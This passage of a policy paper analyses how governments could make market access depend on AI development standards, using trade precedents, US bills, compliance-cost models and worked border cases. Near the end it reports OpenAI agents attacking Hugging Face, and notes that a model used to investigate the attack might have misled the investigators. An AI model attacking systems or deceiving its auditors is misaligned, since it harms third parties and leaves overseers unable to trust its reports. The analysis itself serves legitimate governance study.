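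Fixed compliance costs are also higher per tonne for small exporters. If a verifier's visit costs €15,000, a mill that sells 50,000 tonnes to Europe pays 30 cents a tonne, while one that sells 500 tonnes pays €30. Tracing products back to farms raises a similar problem. Suradiredja (2026), in *EUDR*, describes European importers preparing to explain where their palm oil comes from, while Indonesian farmers ask why replacing their ageing trees has become so difficult.

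The EU replies that European factories pay the same carbon price, and that poorer countries can keep the money by pricing carbon themselves. An exemption for poor countries could also attract polluting factories or encourage traders to route goods through them. These are good reasons to charge for emissions wherever they occur, but they do not explain why the EU should keep the money. It could return the revenue to poorer exporting countries, or spend it on measuring equipment and cleaner plants there, without weakening any producer's reason to cut emissions. The EU also has a legal reason to help, since the American offer of technical assistance in the shrimp case helped make the revised measure acceptable.

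The costs of an AI development standard would fall differently, because the companies that train the largest models are rich. In poorer countries, the costs would fall mainly on small companies that adapt models built by others. A Kenyan start-up that builds a farming assistant on a Chinese open-weight model could not pay for an audit of the Chinese company, and might lose its European customers if the law required one.

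### American threats over digital rules

The United States has reacted more strongly to the EU's digital rules than to its environmental ones. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat competitors. The next day President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). Section 301 lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign policies it considers unfair to American commerce. In June Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

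The Commission answered that Google had broken a published law by favouring its own shopping, hotel and travel services in search results and by stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Most of the companies the Digital Markets Act covers are American, though it also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. An AI rule that applied only above a high level of computing power would likewise cover mostly American and Chinese developers. The EU could defend the threshold as a measure of risk, but American politicians would probably still call it discrimination.

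The threat is powerful because the tariffs need not fall on technology. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade did not shrink, an extra tariff of 5 percentage points would cost about €26.5 billion a year, or 30 times the Google fine. Carmakers and winegrowers would bear much of that cost and have good reason to lobby against a rule on AI testing that doesn't benefit them.

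The United States also uses tariffs to spread a process rule. 冯 (2026) reports in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* that it imposed duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on dozens of economies from 24 July 2026, in the name of fighting forced labour. Unlike the import bans, these duties cover most goods from a country, however the producers treat their workers. A factory can't avoid them by documenting that its supply chain is free of forced labour. The Appellate Body found the same fault in the original shrimp measure, which shut out shrimp even from boats that took care to protect turtles.

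Brazil, which faces the 12.5 percent duty and a separate 25 percent duty, asked for a WTO panel in November. The United States blocked that first request. If Brazil repeats the request and wins, the United States can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges.

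## Proposals to tie market access to AI development standards

A government that acts alone to shut out foreign AI models may lose useful services and face retaliatory tariffs. Several proposals would spread that risk by having many countries set the same condition for market access, so that a developer who ignored it would lose a large part of the world market.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

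The idea of tying market access to AI development standards goes back at least to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would then audit the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certify the country if both were good enough. Members would ban AI products whose supply chains included uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to such countries.

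In one version of the plan, a country would need to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A developer would have to describe its data and hardware to the national regulator before training began and protect the weights from theft. Most of these conditions are AI development standards.

The main reason for certifying countries is secrecy. Only the national regulator sees how a leading developer trains its models, so no international inspector can pass the details to a rival government. Countries too small to run such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

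The drawback is that the plan certifies governments rather than developers. Like the original American shrimp ban, it shuts out careful producers in countries that don't qualify. It also lets in careless companies from certified countries unless their own regulators catch them.

The proposed import ban is also very broad, because it would require any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified country. It would bar a shirt whose designer had sketched it with a model from an uncertified country, although nothing in the shirt would show this and no importer could document it. A ban limited to AI services and products that contain a model would be much easier to enforce.

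Trager and colleagues suggest requiring governments to impose the import ban to be certified themselves. Punishing a rule-breaker is normally expensive for the country that does it, so each government prefers to let others act. Under this rule, a government that spared a favoured trading partner would risk losing its own certificate. But fewer governments might agree to join, and if one very large market left, others could follow.

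### The aviation and money-laundering models

The plan borrows from how governments regulate airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well each government oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results, but it can't ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar all of that country's airlines from the United States if it doesn't. Countries that fail can also get help. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there until the country had resolved the safety concern.

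The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It checks whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations, and separately whether the authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. An AI body would also need to check outcomes, since a government could pass a strict licensing law without hiring anyone to enforce it.

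Trager and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that such systems work. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, and 76 percent of countries complied with the money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Neither figure is strong evidence, because aircraft and radar improved greatly over those 75 years, and the compliance figure measures how many governments adopted the rules, not how much money criminals laundered.

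Airlines also have more reason to cooperate than AI companies do, because a crash kills their customers and destroys their planes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them.

Certification is also harder to refuse when the country is large. The United States can exclude a small country's airlines with little harm to itself. But the American government would be among the first candidates for an AI certificate, and Congress has not yet passed a law regulating the most capable models. If members refused the certificate, they would cut off their own hospitals and software companies from most of the leading models. If they granted it anyway, other countries would have little reason to meet the standard. A rule that judged each developer separately would avoid this all-or-nothing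 choice.

### Clubs, a draft treaty and computing permits

A smaller group of like-minded countries could start sooner. Trager and colleagues consider such clubs compatible with a global system in which all countries follow basic standards and club members follow stricter ones. Members would share sensitive information more readily, but outsiders would see the rules as less legitimate and might be less willing to follow them.

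*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a club of democracies that would make access to the world's largest markets depend on verifiable safety standards. The club would use "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Payment systems could help enforce this, perhaps by blocking payments to uncertified services. The paper argues that developers would then compete on proven safety as well as capability. The club's entry test would matter more than whether it called itself a club of democracies. If it excluded a Chinese developer that had met the standard, it would be an ordinary trade bloc and would give that developer no reason to keep meeting the standard.

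Other proposals rely less on trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose members would restrict research that leads to more capable general AI. They would respond to a rogue project by trying to keep the technology from spreading and, if that failed, using enforcement measures agreed in advance. Lost sales would probably not stop a government that expected more capable AI to give it military dominance. Trade provisions may help with more ordinary aims. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

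The proposal closest to the carbon charge is modeled on a different part of European climate policy, the EU's emissions trading system. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that a developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

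For example, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations might need permits for half that amount if the multiplier were 0.5, and for twice as much if it were 2. At an invented price of €1 million per 10²⁴ operations, the careful developer would pay €12 million and the careless one €48 million. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the multiplier, which evaluators have no agreed way of calculating.

A permit system in one country would also encourage developers to train elsewhere, as carbon prices may drive steelmakers abroad. The equivalent of the border charge would be to require a foreign developer to buy the permits it would have needed to train its model in the permit-issuing country before selling the model there. Christoph does suggest that coalitions recognise each other's audits, so that a developer would not have to prove the same facts to every member.

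### American bills and foreign developers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI bills that Congress is considering. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

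These are general safety bills, so their effect on foreign developers depends largely on their definitions. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition does not mention nationality, so a Chinese company that sold such a model to Americans would seem to qualify.

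But many of the duties apply only to developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The July text counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. If a court read the phrase that way, what a company in Hangzhou paid local engineers and data centres might not count, and a very large developer could fall below the threshold.

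*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's duties for "frontier labs" without distinguishing American labs from foreign ones. The bill's strongest tool would be hard to use abroad, because American evaluators can't work inside a Chinese company unless the company and its government agree. For such a company, the effective sanction would be an order keeping its model off the American market.

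An earlier bill came closer to a market-access rule. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have barred developers from deploying a covered model, including by releasing it as open source, unless they joined a federal evaluation programme. They would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Few foreign companies would give another government all this, so for many of them the rule would have been a ban in practice.

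A draft on Sen. Blackburn's website includes a section on registering foreign AI developers, with a public registry. If registration required developers to name a representative in the United States, American courts could send orders to that representative, much as customs officers can deal with the importer.

### When a developer would comply everywhere

An AI developer can serve the whole world with copies of one set of weights, whereas a steel company has to make every tonne separately. If the developer filters the training data and tests the model early to meet European requirements, customers in Brazil and Japan get the same model. The developer can avoid applying those requirements to the model it sells elsewhere by training a second model for Europe or leaving the European market.

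The cheapest choice depends on five quantities:

- A is the cost of the tests, security, records and audit.
- d is the share of the model's time on the market that it loses because compliance delays the launch.
- W is the model's worldwide profit, meaning income from customers minus the cost of serving them.
- P is the part of that profit earned in the strict market.
- T is the cost of a second training run.

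Complying everywhere costs A + dW, because the delay affects all sales. A separate model for the strict market costs T + A + dP, because only that market has to wait. Withdrawing costs P. The developer therefore complies everywhere if both of these are true:

A + dW < P

d(W − P) < T

The first condition means that the strict market is worth more than the full cost of compliance. The second means that another training run would cost more than the delay in the other markets.

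Suppose a model would earn €7.5 billion over a year, €1.5 billion of it in the EU. The tests and other measures cost €100 million, and a second training run costs €500 million. All these figures are invented.

| The developer's choice | Cost with a two-week delay | Cost with an eight-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | €388 million | €1,254 million |
| Train a separate model for the EU | €658 million | €831 million |
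| Withdraw from the EU | €1,500 million | €1,500 million |

The developer complies everywhere if the delay is two weeks. Once the delay exceeds a little over four weeks, as in the eight-week case, it is cheaper to train a separate European model, and the rest of the world gets one that doesn't comply. In this example the delay matters more than the cost of testing, so a regulator could extend its influence abroad by deciding quickly.

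Market size also matters. A country where the developer would earn only €100 million can't change the developer's behaviour alone, since withdrawing is cheaper than complying. The economic case for a club is that the developer would have €500 million at stake across five such countries with one standard and one shared audit, which is more than the €388 million cost of compliance with a two-week delay.

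A developer might split more cheaply by distilling a small European model from its main one, for perhaps €20 million. Customers might not like the weaker model, and if European profits fell by 30 percent, the developer would lose another €450 million. But if the small model were nearly as good, almost any delay would make splitting worthwhile. A rule could prevent this by also covering the model that produced the training answers.

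The developer could also release the same model everywhere except Europe and finish the European requirements later. A two-week delay would cost only about €158 million, so a developer would usually prefer this option if the law allowed it. If the law required tests only before the European launch, the developer could delay them, and people elsewhere would use the model before the tests were complete. Requiring tests before the developer's own staff used the model would rule this out, because a developer that left the tests until after release would already have missed the deadline.

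A delay could cost more than the formula suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who postpones a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, and those customers might not come back. Its competitors face the same rule only inside the strict market.

Developers may also recover some of the cost through higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another developer's AI and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This incentive helps prevent failures that hurt paying customers, but does much less to prevent criminals from stealing a model and using it against strangers.

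### AI products withheld from Europe

Developers have already delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU, though mostly because of privacy and competition law. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American launch.

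OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Complying was fairly cheap because OpenAI did not have to train a new model.

Meta's case is closest to a dispute over a development standard. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and a central issue was whether it could train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then granted people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though Europeans could still use foreign products built on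 them. Meta charged nothing for the weights, so it lost little direct income by withholding them, and the formula would predict a withdrawal when P is that small.

The EU's AI Act provides a more direct test. It applies to developers that offer models in the EU, regardless of where they trained them, and requires developers of the largest models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused. The signatures suggest that the three companies preferred complying to leaving Europe, but they are weak evidence that the law changed how the companies develop models, since all three already followed some of the code's practices.

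### The cost of exclusion and the models it would miss

If a developer withdraws, its customers may lose much more than the developer loses in profit. A hospital that pays €100,000 a year for a model may save several times that in staff time. Customers lose less if they can switch to a similar model from a developer that complies, but several leading developers might find the same rule too expensive and leave together. Smaller countries face the greatest risk, because developers have the least reason to adapt for them. This is a good argument for short delays and shared audits, and against applying a strict standard only in a small market.

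Critics may also suspect that a government will use safety as an excuse to protect its own AI companies or learn a rival's secrets. An international certifier makes that harder, because the government that gains from an exclusion no longer decides by itself whether the foreign rules are adequate. But politics could also influence the certifier's decisions. Trager and colleagues would give the countries with the most advanced AI industries more say on its board, while keeping a voice for the others. These countries have companies to protect too. Holding domestic developers to the same standard would be a better safeguard, since a government is less likely to invent a pointless requirement if its own companies have to pay for it.

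The hardest objection to answer is that some of the most dangerous models may never be for sale. The AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in many other countries. Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, arguing that private companies do most frontier development, that serious risks will probably appear there first, and that military agreements would take longer.

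A company may also keep its strongest model for its own research, but a market condition can still cover that model if it applies to the whole company. In the example above, Europe could make the €1.5 billion depend on the developer testing and guarding every large model it trains, including those it never sells. The authority would then need an auditor inside the company, because outsiders might not know that the internal model exists.

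Market access rules put no pressure on state laboratories and companies that sell only at home, because they have no foreign sales to lose. Export controls on chips can reach some of them, and Trager and colleagues include such controls in their plan for uncertified countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that these controls work only temporarily, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. The same progress would make it cheaper to train one model for the strict market and another for everyone else.

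## A border design for AI models, worked through

A government could combine devices from all three border laws into one scheme for AI models. No jurisdiction has adopted the illustrative scheme below, although a few of its parts exist. The EU's AI Office can now enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Cooley (2026) explains. But these yearly audits will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak plan could easily pass.

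In the three test cases below, the market is the EU. At each step the authority could use one of three devices:

- A charge like the one on carbon, with a high default fee for developers that don't document their practices.
- A filed statement like the one for coffee, backed by records that an inspector can trace.
- A presumption like the one for Xinjiang, which keeps out models from listed developers until they prove compliance.

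The scheme relies mainly on the filed statement. A developer files once for each new base model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gets a reference number, which later sellers cite. If records are missing, an approved tester examines the model before anyone can sell it, and the developer pays for the examination. The authority lists only developers that file false records, hide serious incidents or refuse all checks. The rules cover only models whose training starts after a published date.

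### A closed model served from abroad

A company in Toronto trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps the weights on its own servers and expects to earn €200 million a year from European customers.

A charge or a presumption could take effect at the first European sale. The July draft of the American FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), has a usable definition that covers making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The first sale is too late for the filed statement, because the company has to test the model before its own staff use it. The scheme therefore requires notice as soon as training passes the threshold, and fingerprints of the weights and test results on the day of each test. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the AI Act already requires developers of the largest models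 to notify the Commission.

The company might claim that its model is below the threshold, and outsiders would have trouble disproving it. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group, listed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations but could not rule out 22 more. Its estimates of computing power from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The authority can respond with a penal default, treating any model that scores as well as those already on file as above the threshold until the developer produces its computing records.

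Under all three devices, the duty falls on the company itself, since there is no importer. It appoints a representative in the EU and pays a deposit of perhaps €10 million, from which the authority can collect fines. Under a presumption, cloud companies and app stores would also have to refuse listed models.

All four standards apply, so the company has to document its early testing, weight security, data filtering and incident reporting. Suppose it submits its test results on 3 March and says staff got access a week later, but an auditor finds 40 researchers using the model from 24 February. Under the filed statement, this is a clear breach. A charge would have to put a price on the seven days of use before the results were submitted, and nobody knows what it should be. A presumption wouldn't apply unless the authority had already listed the company, though the false date would be a reason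 to list it.

Suppose the company has also lost a month of security logs. If the authority charged €2 million for each undocumented standard, the company could pay 1 percent of its European revenue and carry on. That choice is acceptable under a carbon charge, because cutting a tonne of carbon at another factory does as much good. But a stolen model is just as dangerous however much its developer has paid. A three-month delay would cost the company about €50 million in sales and give it a much stronger reason to keep logs, but it would be harsh for one lost month, and no later examination could recover the logs. The scheme instead requires a new security audit and has the company send copies of future logs to an outside body. It delays sales only if the company refuses.

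Checking a charge would mostly require the computing records. Under a presumption, officials would judge whatever the company sent them. The filed statement needs auditors with several kinds of expertise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) rates AI evaluation firms highly for knowledge of AI but notes that they have no experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms have the opposite problem. The scheme therefore uses mixed teams, which work on the company's premises partly because trade agreements may protect its source code. California's legislature has passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

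A charge could only raise the company's bill, and a listing would bar it from the market until it cleared its name. The filed statement lets the authority fine the company and order it to stop taking European customers. The July FRONTIER Act draft set fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order to restrict a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. At that maximum rate, the fines would equal a year of the company's European revenue in about three weeks.

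The most likely failure in this case is that the company files carefully for one model and neglects the others, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness". It also warns that audit findings go out of date if the company later changes a model's filters or tools. The fix is to audit the whole company once a year and let a filing expire when the facts behind it change.

The filings could also be useless. Since August, the EU has been able to enforce a duty to publish summaries of training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assesses 39 summaries, many of which took a long search to find. Only one came from a Chinese developer, most were too vague to be much use, and no developer named the websites it had collected text from. An authority could avoid some of these problems by keeping all filings in one register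 and refusing a reference number to any developer whose filing is incomplete.

### A foreign open-weight model adapted by a local company

A developer in Hangzhou trains a model on 60 trillion tokens, using 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and publishes the weights but no training records. A software company in Porto downloads the weights, trains the model further on 60 million tokens of hotel correspondence and sells the result to hotels as a booking assistant.

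| Part | Charge | Filed statement | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First sale of the assistant | First sale of the assistant | Any business use of a listed developer's weights |
| Duty-holder | Porto company | Porto company, for its own changes | Porto company |
| Evidence | Computing power used by both companies | Base model's reference number, new data and new tests | Proof that the base model met the standards |
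| Missing evidence | Default fee | The authority has the base model tested | The assistant stays off the market |
| Checker | Tax officials | Government testers, with spot checks in Porto | Officials using lineage tests |
| Sanction | Larger bill | Fine or withdrawal of the assistant | Withdrawal until Porto replaces the base model |

The case fails at the evidence step under all three devices. The Porto company can document the hotel correspondence and report incidents involving its assistant, but it can't find out whether the Hangzhou developer filtered its data or tested the model before staff used it. Securing the weights no longer matters once a model is published.

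Earlier notice would help, especially for models due for open release, since compliance may be harder to secure afterwards, according to the AI Act's preamble (European Union, 2024). But the Hangzhou developer sells nothing in Europe and has little reason to give notice. The authority also cannot simply transfer the developer's duties to the Porto company, which modified the model using a millionth of the original computing power. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power.

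The authority can fix this by commissioning one test of the published weights and giving the model a reference number that every company that adapts it can cite. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of an outside evaluation at about €410,000 for a model of this size. If 100 European companies had adapted the model and split the cost of one evaluation, each would pay about €4,100 instead of €410,000. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is a precedent.

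The testers should first try to remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training, since any user could do the same. The result gives a rough idea of the worst an ordinary adaptation could do. The Porto company would need a new test only if it trained the model on hazardous material or connected it to something dangerous, such as laboratory equipment.

This repair replaces much of the development standard with a product standard. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the authority can stop the sale in Porto but can't recall the weights. A charge or a presumption would do no better, since either would punish the Porto company for records it never had.

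### A device containing a distilled model

An importer in Rotterdam brings in 20,000 home robots, which sell for €900 each. Every robot contains a 4-billion-parameter model that works offline. The factory bought the model from a contractor that has since closed. Its answers resemble those of a large American model, but also those of two Chinese models, and nobody has kept the training data.

| Part | Charge | Filed statement | Presumption |
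|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Import under a listed customs code | Import, and each later change of model | Suspicion that a listed developer's model is inside |
| Duty-holder | Importer | Importer | Importer |
| Evidence | Computing power of the model and its teachers | Names of the teachers, training answers and test results | Proof that no listed developer's model contributed |
| Missing evidence | Fee based on the largest possible teacher | Laboratory test before customs releases the robots | The robots stay in port |
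| Checker | Customs and tax officials | Approved laboratory | Customs officials using lineage tests |
| Sanction | Larger bill | Refusal of entry, recall or a block on updates | Re-export or destruction |

This is the only case in which customs officers can hold a container, but the model inside the robots falls below the size threshold. If the contractor used 2 trillion tokens, training took about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or 1/2,000 of the amount that requires a filing, though the teacher model may have been far above the threshold.

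A charge based on the largest possible teacher would have the same defect as the EU's default for imported electricity. It would give the importer a strong reason to produce evidence that no longer exists. A presumption would stop too many lawful goods. Suppose 1,000 device models arrive in a year and 20 of them descend from a listed developer's model. A lineage test that catches 80 percent of those but flags 3 percent of the others would stop 16 correctly and about 29 wrongly.

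The records of early testing and filtering are gone, and the weights are in 20,000 robots that anybody can take apart. The importer can still meet the incident standard by reporting injuries or hijacked robots. For the other standards, the scheme has to rely on tests of the finished model. A small model will often lack the abilities that worry regulators most, and if the tests confirm this, the robots can enter regardless of where the model came from. The authority investigates the model's lineage only if it does surprisingly well at something dangerous.

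The Future Society's lowest estimate for an outside evaluation was roughly €101,000, for a model about 20 times larger. That is about €5 per robot for the 20,000 robots, but an importer of 200 would pay €505 per robot. Importers of the same robot should therefore be able to cite the same test, like companies that adapt the same open-weight model.

To control model changes after sale, the authority could require robots to accept only updates whose fingerprints the importer has filed. From a set date, it could also require device makers to keep their distillation records. Importers could write this duty into their contracts with the makers.

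### Filings, auditors and costs

The workload depends first on the number of large models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from 24 at the end of 2026 to 47 a year later, which means about 23 new models in 2027. The forecast is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Neither forecast counts later versions built on the same base model.

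The estimate below assumes 20 new base models a year from 10 developers, which is plausible given that the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from 12 developers. It also assumes that each base model has three major updates a year and that each update needs a supplement. The authority would therefore receive 80 filings a year, 20 for base models and 60 supplements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says how long each level of audit lasts but not how many people it takes, so the staffing figures are assumptions too:

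- A yearly audit of one company takes six people 60 working days, or 360 auditor-days.
- An examination of one base model takes five people 20 working days, or 100 auditor-days.
- A check of one supplement takes 5 auditor-days.

The total is 10 × 360 + 20 × 100 + 60 × 5 = 5,900 auditor-days a year, or 295 per base model. If an auditor works 200 days a year, the scheme needs about 30 full-time auditors. That is nearly as many people as METR employs, though only some of the auditors would have to be AI testers. Ten more base models a year would require about six more auditors.

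At an assumed €2,000 a day, audits cost €590,000 per base model. Testing also uses a lot of computing power. TNW reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, supplied free by OpenAI, to investigate OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Allowing €400,000 per base model for computing brings the outside costs to €990,000. The Future Society's estimates for the developer's own evaluations and paperwork add about €1 million, for a total of roughly €2 million.

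To compare this with the cost of training, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula:

training cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They use a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They put utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice, at 15 to 35 percent for most training. A chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore costs about $250 million at the midpoints of both ranges, and between $120 million and $560 million across the full ranges.

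At an assumed rate of one dollar to the euro, the €2 million is 0.8 percent of the cost of the training run, with a range of 0.4 to 1.7 percent. It is an even smaller share of the whole research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion spending on research computing in 2024. The Future Society's figure was 0.07 percent, mainly because it compared the cost with an investment of nearly €2 billion that included buying the chips. These percentages leave out the costs of better security and any launch delay, which could be much larger.

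AI may reduce the work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. In METR's investigation, an OpenAI model read more than 70,000 messages, far more than people could have read in the time. But the work took six days instead of the planned two. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model reading the messages had misled them. An auditor could lower that risk by using another company's model.

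A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as in the AI Act, would cover about 40 new models in 2027 on Kumar and Manning's forecast. The same €2 million would then be about 8 percent of the cost of the smallest training run covered. The number of models above any fixed threshold grows every year. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating its threshold. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But as that threshold rose, a developer could avoid filing for a model as powerful as one that had required a filing the year before.

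Requiring a filing for every adapted model would have a much larger effect. The table below counts all 1.15 million model pages added to Hugging Face in 2025 as adapted models, which somewhat overstates the number. It assumes that companies sell 1 percent of them in the EU. The row for 10²⁵ operations assumes 40 base models from 15 developers.

| What must be filed | Filings a year | Auditor-days | Full-time auditors |
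|---|---|---|---|
| Base models above 10²⁶ operations and major updates | 80 | 5,900 | 30 |
| Base models above 10²⁵ operations and major updates | 160 | 10,000 | 50 |
| As in the first row, plus a half-day check of each adapted model sold in the EU | 11,580 | 11,650 | 58 |
| As in the first row, plus a half-day check of every adapted model | 1.15 million | 581,000 | 2,900 |
| As in the first row, plus a full examination of each adapted model sold in the EU | 11,580 | 1.16 million | 5,800 |

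A full examination would cost €200,000 for each adapted model. The Porto company spent less than €300 on computing power to train its booking assistant, by Denain and Wu's formula. Even a half-day check, at €1,000, would cost more than three times that.
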